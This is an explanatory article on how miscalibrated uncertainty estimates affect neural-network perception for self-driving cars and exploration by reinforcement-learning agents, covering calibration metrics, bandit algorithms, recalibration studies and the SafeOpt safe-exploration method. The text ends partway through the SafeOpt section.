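# Miscalibrated uncertainty in safe exploration and in self-driving perception

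## What does it mean for an uncertainty estimate to be miscalibrated?

An uncertainty estimate is a number or range that a machine-learning system outputs with a prediction to express how likely the prediction is to be wrong. The estimate is miscalibrated when it doesn't match the errors the system actually makes. Meteorologists worked on this problem for decades before computer scientists did. A forecaster can check, for example, whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. In machine learning, calibration becomes especially important when a system acts on the estimate without human review, as a self-driving car or an agent that learns by trial and error does.

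Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it try actions and observe the reward or damage that follows. A walking robot might search for controller settings that make it faster without making it fall. Before each trial, it must choose between settings it has tried and untried ones, for which it must rely on its own estimate of what could happen. Researchers call this safe exploration when some outcomes are unacceptable even during learning. The robot may fall if its estimate is too confident, and it may keep to slow settings or waste trials on bad ones if the estimate is not confident enough.

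In a self-driving car, perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, usually with a confidence score for each. A second program, the planner, picks a speed and a path using that list as its only information about the road. If an entry is wrong but has a high score, the planner has no basis for driving more cautiously. Too much uncertainty about a clear road can also make the car brake unnecessarily.

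### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a system that picks a class (pedestrian, cyclist, car), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

About 80 of every 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If only 65 are, the system is overconfident, meaning that its uncertainty estimates are too low for how often it is wrong. If 95 are, it is underconfident.

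Other predictions are of a quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and for these the system can give an interval. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) extends the definition to such intervals. A 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. If only 60 in 100 of a car's 90% intervals for distance contain the true distance, the intervals are too narrow and the car's software is overconfident. If 99 in 100 contain it, the intervals are wider than they need to be.

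Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single prediction. A detection with a score of 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome refutes the score. Calibrated scores are useful because they help people decide what to do. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a program that checks retinal scans for disease. A scan with a 0.1% chance of disease and a scan with a 30% chance both count as "probably healthy", yet a doctor would order further tests for the second patient, provided that about 30% of patients given that score have the disease.

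A forecast can pass this test and still be nearly worthless. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular day. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) uses this example to show that calibration is a minimal requirement. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) assigns losses to a similar case, with 1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, 3 for getting wet without one, and 0 otherwise. Taking the umbrella then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of rain is above 25%.

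With the constant 30% forecast, a person following this rule carries the umbrella every day and has a total loss of 70 over 100 days, 1 for each dry day. A second forecaster announces 10% on fifty of the days and 50% on the other fifty. This forecaster is also calibrated, so it rains on 5 of the first fifty days and 25 of the second fifty. The person now leaves the umbrella at home on the 10% days, losing 15 from the five soakings, and carries it on the 50% days, losing 25 from the dry days. The total loss falls to 40, so the second forecaster is much more useful than the first, although both are equally well calibrated.

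Two equally calibrated forecasts can differ in sharpness, which Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define as the concentration of the predictions. Sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, whereas calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together. In their simulation, each of 10,000 outcomes comes from a bell curve with variance 1 and a centre that changes each time. One forecaster knows the centre each time, while a second ignores it and always issues the long-run distribution, with variance 2. The standard check for calibration does not distinguish them, although the second forecaster's 90% intervals are about 40% wider. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because an overconfident forecast can also be sharp.

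### Putting a number on the gap

Most studies summarise miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

| Score | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Direction |
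|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | overconfident |
| 0.6 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | underconfident |

Each group holds half of the detections, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.175.

The absolute values stop overconfidence in one group from cancelling underconfidence in the other. Across all 200 detections, average confidence is 0.75 and average accuracy is 0.725, so comparing only the averages would give a gap of 0.025, which seems harmless. But a planner that ignores every detection with confidence below 0.8 would accept 30 false objects from the first group and discard 75 real ones from the second, even though the second group is more accurate.

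However, the single number does not show the direction of the error. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes reporting the overconfident and underconfident parts separately, which would give 0.10 and 0.075 in this example. The split is useful for a car or an agent because the two parts lead to different accidents.

A system can also easily get a low ECE without giving informative scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a system can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy. Here that means giving all 200 detections a score of 0.725, like the constant rain forecast. In one training run in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026), the classifier collapsed and did no better than chance, but its ECE was about 0.0025. The successful run had an ECE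 of 0.075, so selecting by ECE alone would have favoured the collapsed classifier.

One safeguard is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). It penalises both poor calibration and a lack of sharpness. The 200 detections score 0.230, of which 0.031 comes from miscalibration. The remaining 0.199 would persist even if the scores were perfectly corrected to 0.70 and 0.75, and it is almost exactly what the constant score of 0.725 achieves. The detector's scores therefore contain hardly any information about which detections are right, and correcting the scores cannot add any.

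ECE values are safer to compare within one study than across studies, partly because studies bin predictions differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions and warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

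What a system should do about uncertainty depends on its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, a perception network trained on few photographs of mobility scooters is uncertain about them, and more photographs would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the world. If a distant figure covers six pixels in fog, those pixels fit a pedestrian and a signpost about equally well, and more such images would not change that. Küppers (2023) draws the same distinction for driving in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* and adds that both kinds affect the safety of the whole system.

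The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can shift with the model. A robot's wheels may seem to slip at random, but much of the slipping may become predictable once the model includes floor humidity. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) therefore calls aleatoric uncertainty irreducible only within a chosen model class, and *Position* (2025) argues that the label depends on which definition and models a researcher starts from.

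*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) challenges the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data removes, because the definition doesn't specify which data. Suppose all training data come from one location, where outcomes are fair coin flips. At a second location, the outcome is either always heads or always tails, but nobody knows which. A million observations at the first location leave the odds at the second at 50–50, while a single observation at the second would reveal the answer. The uncertainty about the second location is a lack of knowledge, yet no amount of data from the first reduces it. If a small fraction of the data does come from the second location, the uncertainty shrinks, but the total number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that fraction.

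Young's construction is artificial, but the situation it describes is real, at least for an agent that gathers its own data. As long as the agent keeps to familiar actions, it is sampling at the first location.

### How neural networks produce an uncertainty estimate

The most common uncertainty estimate requires no extra computation. A classifier's last layer computes one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Researchers usually treat the largest of these numbers as the probability that the classifier's answer is correct.

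Rudner and Toner give two reasons to distrust that reading. First, models are trained to produce accurate outputs, so a prediction scored at 99.9% is not guaranteed to be more reliable than one scored at 95%. Second, the scores must add up to 1 across the available classes, so the model cannot answer "none of the above". A program that reads handwritten postcodes has to divide its probability among ten digits even when the image shows a squashed insect.

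Several methods try to measure what the softmax leaves out.

- **Dropout sampling** switches off a random selection of the network's units and runs the same input again, many times over. The mean of the outputs serves as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty.
- **An ensemble** consists of several networks with separate training runs. Where their predictions differ widely, uncertainty is high.
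- **A Gaussian process** is a statistical model that can replace a network or work alongside one. It gives a mean and a variance for an unknown function at every input, with small variance near observed points and larger variance far from them. How fast the variance grows depends on an assumption, the kernel, about how smooth the function is.

None of these is calibrated by construction. Kuleshov and colleagues compared a form of dropout with an ensemble on eight small datasets, using a calibration error that sums squared gaps (so the figures are not ECEs). The ensemble did far better on a dataset of robot-arm movements (0.027 against 0.228) but far worse on one of stock prices (0.229 against 0.039). A more basic weakness of ensembles is that all the members may agree on the same wrong answer. Young proves a version of this in which, under some kinds of training, the members' disagreement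 shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Under other kinds, the disagreement reflects the random numbers at the start of training. Ensembles often work well in practice, as Rudner and Toner say, but the members' disagreement can differ from the epistemic uncertainty it is used to estimate.

### Why networks become overconfident

The usual training loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Minderer and colleagues note that with unlimited data, minimizing this loss would produce a perfectly calibrated model. But real training sets are finite, and a large network can fit every example in one.

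Suppose the first class in the softmax example is correct. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 4 and 2 doesn't change the prediction, but it raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 and lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. So once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident about all of them. That confidence is justified on the training set but not on new images, where the network makes more mistakes.

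Guo and colleagues brought this to wide attention in 2017. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of 1990s design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a modern one with 110 layers was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (a rescaling of signals between layers) and a weaker penalty on large weights. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those same images rose, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that any single factor causes miscalibration, and the mechanism is better established than the factors that contribute to it.

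*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that estimate the shape of a scene from images and found them overconfident wherever the data allowed a check. The overconfidence was worst where the models were most confident. The researchers then trained the part of a model that outputs confidence until it reached the optimum of its loss. It was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on held-out ones, and longer training did not help.

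### Newer models and distribution shift

Newer image classifiers do not reliably follow the rule of thumb, drawn from the 2017 result, that better networks are worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models and found that some of the newest and most accurate, notably vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Neither size nor the amount of preliminary training data fully explained the difference. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then tested a later generation and found underconfidence instead of overconfidence. ConvNeXt, with 86.2% accuracy on the standard ImageNet photographs, had an ECE of 0.094 because it was underconfident. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 0.038.

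Those figures come from photographs much like the training photographs. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Rudner and Toner's example is a car that learned to drive in San Francisco and then has to drive in a Boston winter. Calibration measured in San Francisco applies only to conditions like San Francisco's. The same limit applies to the standard repairs, which are recalibration with held-out data and conformal prediction (which builds ranges that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate). A later section covers both.

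Hekler and colleagues simulated shift with blur, fog, snow and other corruptions at five levels of severity, and also used new sets of real photographs. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. The older models were already overconfident and became more so. The newer models' ECE fell as the images got worse, partly because these models had been underconfident and the push towards overconfidence offset this. The lower ECE therefore doesn't by itself show that they were robust to shift, and their accuracy still fell.

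In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models released in 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence in their answers. Their confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy science questions and badly overconfident on hard ones. When they guessed a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence averaged 34%, but their true chance of being right was under 10%. One explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so accuracy drops faster than confidence as a task gets harder. A similar effect probably accounts for part of the miscalibration of image classifiers under distribution shift.

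The later stages of training seem to worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews studies in which models were fairly well calibrated after initial training on text but lost that calibration when developers trained them further to follow instructions and please human raters. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), most instruction-following models that take images as well as text were also poorly calibrated, with an ECE above 0.25 in the majority of tests. It is hard to tell from public documents whether the newest systems are better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

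So neural networks are not inherently overconfident or underconfident, and Hekler and colleagues did not isolate why their newer image models were underconfident. One of their results suggests that this underconfidence is easily lost. When they retrained the same architectures on medical images, which are far scarcer, and then corrupted images of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error for all the models, including ConvNeXt. A driving system also depends on specialised data, so it would be unwise to assume that its detector will behave as well as the newer models did on ImageNet. Küppers tested common object detectors directly and found them miscalibrated about both what an object is and where it is.

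## How does miscalibration change what a learning agent explores?

An agent that learns by trial and error collects its own training data. A detector that is overconfident about mobility scooters will still encounter them on the road, but an agent that is overconfident about an action may never take it again, and so never collect the data that could correct its belief. How harmful this is depends on how the agent uses its uncertainty to choose actions. The most widely studied rule is optimism, in which the agent judges each action by the best outcome that its uncertainty estimate allows.

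### Optimism

In its simplest form, the agent gives each action the score

estimated mean reward + 2 × standard deviation of that estimate

and takes the action with the highest score. The second term, the exploration bonus, gives the agent a reason to try actions it knows little about.

Suppose the walking robot has one familiar setting that gives a steady reward of 0.64, so that setting gets no bonus. Rewards from the other settings vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.5. After *n* trials of such a setting, the estimate of its mean has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*, and the bonus is 1/√*n*.

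Suppose a poor setting has a mean of 0.4, which the robot estimates correctly. After 4 trials the setting scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the robot tries it again. After 18 trials the score has fallen to 0.636, and the robot returns to the familiar setting. If the stated deviation is three times too large, the bonus is 3/√*n*, and the robot needs 157 trials to drop the poor setting. Each trial loses 0.24 compared with the familiar setting, so the 139 extra trials lose about 33 in total.

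Overconfidence can instead make the robot permanently abandon a better setting. Another setting has a true mean of 0.7, higher than the familiar one's, but after four unlucky trials the robot estimates it at 0.5. Luck this bad happens about one time in five. With the correct deviation, the setting scores 1.0, so the robot tries it again and the estimate climbs towards 0.7. With a deviation four times too small, it scores only 0.625, so the robot never tries it again and loses 0.06 on every later trial. After about 560 trials, the total loss exceeds the 33 from underconfidence, and it keeps growing.

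The full version of the rule is the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985. For rewards whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, the bonus of an action after *N* trials is

√(2 log(*T*²/δ) / *N*),

where *T* is the number of rounds and δ is a small accepted probability of failure. With 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 5.8 standard deviations instead of 2.

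The guarantee depends on the extra width. Suppose every estimate lies within its bonus of the truth. The best action then scores at least its true mean, so any action chosen over it must score at least that much too. No action's score exceeds its own true mean by more than twice its bonus, so each choice loses at most twice the chosen action's bonus, which shrinks each time that action is tried. If the bonus is too small, the best action can score below its true mean, and the agent can keep choosing a worse one indefinitely.

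The guarantee therefore needs large enough bonuses, which is a weaker condition than calibration. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes a "calibrated" model and describes the assumption as crucial for exploration, but it requires only that, with high probability, errors everywhere stay below a multiple of the stated deviation. A needlessly wide confidence band also meets this condition, and such bands occur in practice. In *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026), a study of automated search over neural-network designs, the intervals of an optimistic Gaussian process contained the true value about 99% of the time, whatever coverage level the researchers requested.

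*Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2021) gives an example of the opposite error. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to a function that is slow or difficult to evaluate, using a probabilistic model to pick each next input. The paper's test function has its lowest point between 0.6 and 0.9 and a local minimum near 0.2. Two searches started from the same three points, all outside the 0.6 to 0.9 region. The first used an ordinary Gaussian process, which was overconfident in that region, so the search never sampled there and stayed near 0.2. The second compared its model's uncertainty intervals with the outcomes and widened them because they were too narrow, which led it straight to the lowest point. In some repetitions, the starting points were close to the lowest point and the two searches did about equally well.

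Overconfidence can also develop during a search. In *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026), Li and Luo point out that a search takes most of its samples near the best point so far, and that this region guides its next choice. If the model's assumptions are slightly wrong there, its stated uncertainty can shrink faster than its errors. They therefore give each observation less weight. In a small illustration, a search that did this by treating the noise variance as ten times larger reached one of the two highest peaks by its tenth step, while the ordinary search was still on a lower one.

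### Mistaking noise for ignorance

The robot's bonus shrinks because it uses the uncertainty of the estimated mean, which is epistemic. The variation in the rewards is aleatoric and stays at 0.5 however many trials the robot makes. If the robot used 0.5 in place of 0.5/√*n*, the poor setting would always score 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4, and the robot would never return to the familiar one.

Researchers call this mistake the noisy-TV problem. When ordinary rewards are rare, designers often give an agent an extra "curiosity" reward for observations that it predicts badly. This works as long as bad predictions are a sign of something to learn. But an agent in a maze with a television showing static can never learn to predict the next picture. Once it has learned the rest of the maze, only the static still earns it the curiosity reward.

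*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proposes fixing this by estimating how noisy each outcome is and subtracting that estimate from the reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) instead rewards learning progress, the amount by which the latest training reduced the prediction error. The agent then gets almost no reward for watching static, because the old and new models predict it equally badly.

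Hou and colleagues compared seven methods on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In a noisy version of the task, they added an action that freezes the car and returns random numbers. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each method visited, averaged over five runs. The results for four of the seven methods show the range.

| Source of the curiosity reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
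|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress was the most robust to noise, but without noise it covered less than several other methods. Ensemble disagreement lost a third of its coverage under noise, even though it should in principle measure only epistemic uncertainty. Hou and colleagues argue that methods that separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty usually need a lot of data before they can do so, and that noise dominates exploration until then.

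### Thompson sampling with a wrong posterior

Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of the bonus. For each action, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the mean reward. This distribution, called the posterior, combines the agent's initial assumption (the prior) with the rewards so far. In each round, the agent draws one value from each action's posterior and takes the action with the highest value. When an action's mean reward is uncertain, the agent sometimes draws a high value for it and so tries it.

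Computing the exact posterior is impractical for complicated models, so agents have to sample from an approximation. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019), Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke studied the effect of errors in that approximation. In their example, two actions have true means of 0.6 and 0.5, but the prior ranks them in the wrong order, with means of 0.1 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. They ran 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds each to compare three agents. One used the exact posterior, another used standard deviations 4.5 times the correct size, and the third used standard deviations 0.3 times the correct size. Both agents that used approximations had more regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action, than the agent that used the exact posterior.

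The narrow posterior fails because the agent rarely samples a value high enough to make it try the better action. Trials of the worse action soon bring its estimate down to about 0.5, while the estimate for the untried better action remains at 0.1. With the exact posterior, which has a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent then samples a higher value for the better action about once in 5 rounds. With a standard deviation of 0.15, it does so about once in 260 rounds, so in many runs of 100 rounds it never tries the better action.

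The agent with the wide posterior tries both actions and learns which is better, but still picks the worse one too often. Phan and colleagues checked this by giving an exact sampler the beliefs that the wide approximation had built up. It did as well as an agent that had used exact sampling throughout, so underconfidence had harmed the agent's choices but not the data it collected. This also explains why forcing the agent to pick at random with probability 1/*t* in round *t* reduced the regret of the narrow approximation, which lacked data, but did not help the wide one.

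They also proved that a small approximation error does not guarantee low regret. For any error threshold, they constructed a worst-case approximation that stays within it and still makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, *T*. In a counterexample from *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020), even an error that shrinks as 1/√*n* can still produce regret that grows as √*T*. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that, when rewards depend linearly on known features, regret keeps its usual growth rate if two different measures of the error stay bounded, but bounding only one of them is not enough.

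### Recalibrating the agent's model

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether correcting agents' uncertainty improves their performance. Their agents are model-based, meaning they learn to predict what follows each action and plan with those predictions. The method adds the correction as one extra step in the usual loop of learning and planning.

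1. Run the agent with its current model and add what happens to the data.
2. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the model on the training set.
4. Fit a recalibrator on the calibration set.
5. Plan with the recalibrated predictions, and return to step 1.

To fit the recalibrator, the program records where each real outcome fell in the distribution the model predicted for it. If only 70% of outcomes fell below the predicted 90th percentile, the recalibrator changes 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves the model itself unchanged.

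The first test used LinUCB, a version of the UCB algorithm that receives a description of the situation before each choice and models rewards as a linear function of that description. The figures are total rewards over 2,000 examples, averaged over ten trials.

| Dataset | LinUCB | Recalibrated LinUCB | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1209.8 | 1210.3 | 1231.8 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1176.3 | 1174.6 | 1202.3 |
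| Mushroom | 1429.4 | 1676.1 | 3122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 | 677.8 | 1200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 | 198.9 | 1200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 | 603.7 | 1200.0 |

Recalibration made no difference on the synthetic data, where the linear assumption holds and the original uncertainty was already sound. It helped on all four real datasets, although the Mushroom gain is uncertain because results varied widely between trials. Recalibration nearly tripled the reward on Census, but the algorithm still earned only about half of the possible reward because a linear model cannot represent the data well.

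It is less clear whether better uncertainty estimates produced these gains. Malik and colleagues examined rounds on Covertype where only the recalibrated algorithm chose correctly. In those rounds, the original algorithm had underestimated the best action's reward and overestimated the reward of the action it took. Those are errors in the centre of the prediction as well as in its width. Recalibration can shift both, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

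The second test was a planning problem in which an agent orders perishable goods for a shop each day. The agent loses a point for every item that spoils and every item a customer wants but cannot buy. Malik and colleagues used sales records for the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain and a neural network that predicts demand for the next five days.

| | Recalibrated | Original | Simple rule (stock 1.5 times expected demand) |
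|---|---|---|---|
| Items spoiled | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Items out of stock | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total reward | −16,793 | −20,506 | −25,516 |

With the original model, the agent ordered too little food, so the shelves were often empty, though little spoiled. Recalibrating the model more than doubled spoilage but nearly halved shortages. These figures give an 18% reduction in total loss, although the paper's text gives 14%.

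The third test used simulated robots and a planner built on an ensemble of neural networks. On HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body learns to run, the recalibrated agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. It did at least as well as the original agent on the other two tasks. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, recalibration narrowed the uncertainty of early predictions, so the original model had been underconfident there.

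### What the theorem guarantees

Malik and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for these gains. They prove that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) has the same value under any calibrated model as in the real environment. Value here means expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If this held for every policy an agent might consider, planning with a calibrated model would be as good as planning with a perfectly accurate one.

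The proof rests on averages. Let *X* be the current state and action, *Y* the next state, and *Q* a calibrated model. For any function *G* of the next state, such as its value,

average of *G*(*Y*) over the real data = average of *G*(*Y*) when *X* comes from the data and *Y* from *Q*.

This is true, but it describes an average over everything the agent does, and planning requires comparing actions in a particular state. Suppose the robot walks on tile and carpet equally often and has used a slow and a fast setting equally often on each.

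| Floor | Setting | True chance of staying upright | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile | slow | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tile | fast | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Carpet | slow | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Carpet | fast | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The model is perfectly calibrated. When it predicts 0.7, the robot stays upright 70% of the time (the average of 0.5 and 0.9), and when it predicts 0.4, the robot stays upright 40% of the time. Its overall average of 0.55 is also right. But on tile the model ranks the two settings in the wrong order, so a robot that follows it will choose the fast setting.

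Collecting more data may not expose the mistake. If the robot now always chooses the setting with the higher prediction, it walks fast on tile and slowly on carpet. The model predicts 0.7 every time and the robot stays upright 70% of the time, so the model still passes the calibration check, even though the best policy would keep the robot upright 75% of the time. Checking calibration separately for each floor would reveal the error, but an agent with thousands of possible states seldom has enough data to check each one.

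The theorem is also limited in practice because it requires the model to be calibrated on the states and actions that the policy being evaluated would produce. A planner compares policies that the agent has never followed, but the calibration set comes from the agent's past behaviour. This is distribution shift again, caused here by the agent's own change of policy. Deshpande and Kuleshov later extended the result from discrete outcomes to continuous quantities, but their version is still an average over a data distribution.

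Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model may work well as long as it ranks the actions correctly. They also list two practical limits of recalibration. It can produce intervals that are correct on average but too wide to be useful if the original predictions come from different families of distributions. It also becomes hard to compute when a prediction has many interdependent parts, and their own experiments corrected each part separately. So calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good choices, and whether it helps in practice has to be tested.

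### Later evidence

The later experiments gave conflicting results. In *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2024), a new algorithm had better-calibrated bounds and lower regret than the algorithms it was compared with. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) corrected a Bayesian optimiser's uncertainty as it searched, and found lower minima on all four test functions, though with only five runs each. *HopCast* (2025) put a calibrated model into an ensemble-based planner like the one Malik and colleagues used. The results were mixed, with the ordinary ensemble doing better at balancing a pole and at reaching with a robot arm.

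The most thorough test is evidence against recalibration. In *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) ran 1,000 searches of 100 evaluations with each of four types of model. Across all the types, worse calibration went with higher regret (a correlation of 0.28), but within a type the correlation mostly disappeared (0.02 for Gaussian processes). So some types of model are both better calibrated and better at the task, but calibration does not seem to be the reason they are better at it. Recalibrating the Gaussian processes reduced their calibration error from 0.017 to 0.012, but their total regret rose from 6.8 to 8.9.

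A likely reason is that a search produces too little data to recalibrate with. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of 20 outcomes that fall inside its 80% intervals can easily range from 62% to 98%. A recalibrator that corrects for such a deviation makes a good model worse. In the experiments of Malik and colleagues, LinUCB had up to 2,000 examples to learn from, which may be why recalibration helped there.

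Foldager and colleagues also multiplied the models' predicted standard deviations by constants from 0.01 to 100. Moderate changes had little effect on regret, but regret rose quickly once calibration became bad enough. At equal calibration error, overconfident models did better than underconfident ones, which seems to contradict the robot example. The difference may be due to search length, since the robot's overconfidence became the worse error only after about 560 trials, and these searches stopped at 100.

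A designer can correct an error that is the same everywhere by changing the multiplier. If every standard deviation is three times too small, raising the multiplier from 2 to 6 gives exactly the scores of a correct model. But no single multiplier can repair errors that differ between actions or change over time. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found an error of this kind in a published ensemble of five predictors that models a four-legged robot's movements. The predictors' disagreement was a good guide to which predictions would be worst, but 100 steps ahead, the truth lay within one stated standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, instead of the expected 68%.

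Much of this came from how the code makes long predictions. After each step, it gives all five predictors the same averaged state to continue from, so their errors build up without their disagreement growing. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, coverage rose to 33%. A separate correction for each prediction length brought coverage to about the right level, but the true value was still more than two standard deviations from the prediction too often. Singh did not train a robot with the model, so the effect on performance is unknown.

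Exploration driven by uncertainty is sometimes worse than none. Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, compared 15 models on nine search problems, several of them in chemistry and materials science. Calibration did not predict which models would find good solutions, and the quality of their predictions mattered more. On a search for porous materials, one neural network had a final regret of 0.88 when it picked the candidate with the best predicted value, and 6.13 when it used its own uncertainty to explore. Picking the best prediction works when a model can first learn from plenty of easily obtained approximate data, as these models could. An agent that must find a distant reward by trial and error has no such data and needs some incentive to visit new states.

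In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied why optimistic exploration often fails with neural networks. In a simple curve-fitting test, an ensemble of ten networks became confident in the gaps between clusters of data, so an optimistic agent would have had no reason to explore them. When the researchers added to each network a fixed random function designed to behave like a Gaussian process, the uncertainty grew with distance from the data, as it should.

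A good estimate was not enough by itself, because the places worth exploring keep changing as the agent learns, and the network that chooses actions has to keep up. In a U-shaped maze, more and more of the network's units stopped responding during training, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new places. Partly resetting the network's weights at regular intervals kept the agent exploring. With these changes and a more stable way of carrying uncertainty from one step to the next, the agent reached more new states and earned higher rewards than agents using the other exploration methods tested.

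## What happens when a safety guarantee rests on a wrong confidence band?

In the previous section, a wrong uncertainty estimate reduced the agent's rewards. When a bad trial can break a robot or hurt a patient, the agent also needs a rule that prevents such trials. The best-known rule of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They proved that, with a high probability chosen by the user, every trial in the search will be safe. The proof relies on a confidence band, a lower and an upper limit on an unknown function at every input. In practice, programmers nearly always replace the band in the proof with a narrower one.

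One of Sui and colleagues' examples is therapy after a spinal cord injury. Implanted electrodes stimulate the spinal cord, and clinicians look for the stimulation pattern that activates the leg muscles most. Bad patterns are often painful and hold back recovery, so every pattern the clinicians try, as well as the one they finally choose, must produce a response above some threshold.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

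SafeOpt searches for the setting *x* with the highest score *f*(*x*), but may only try settings whose score is at least a threshold *h*. The user supplies one or more settings already known to be safe. A Gaussian process then estimates the score of every setting, with a mean μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*). Each round has four steps.

1. Compute the band μ(*x*) ± βσ(*x*), where the multiplier β sets the width. If an earlier round gave a tighter limit for a setting, keep that limit.
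2. Extend the safe set, the settings that the algorithm currently permits itself to try. This step uses a slope limit *L*, the fastest rate at which the score can change. A new setting joins if some setting already in the set has a lower limit of at least *h* + *L* × the distance between the two.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could still be the best one, and those that could add new settings to the safe set if their scores turn out to be high.
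4. Of these, try the setting with the widest band, and update the Gaussian process with the result.

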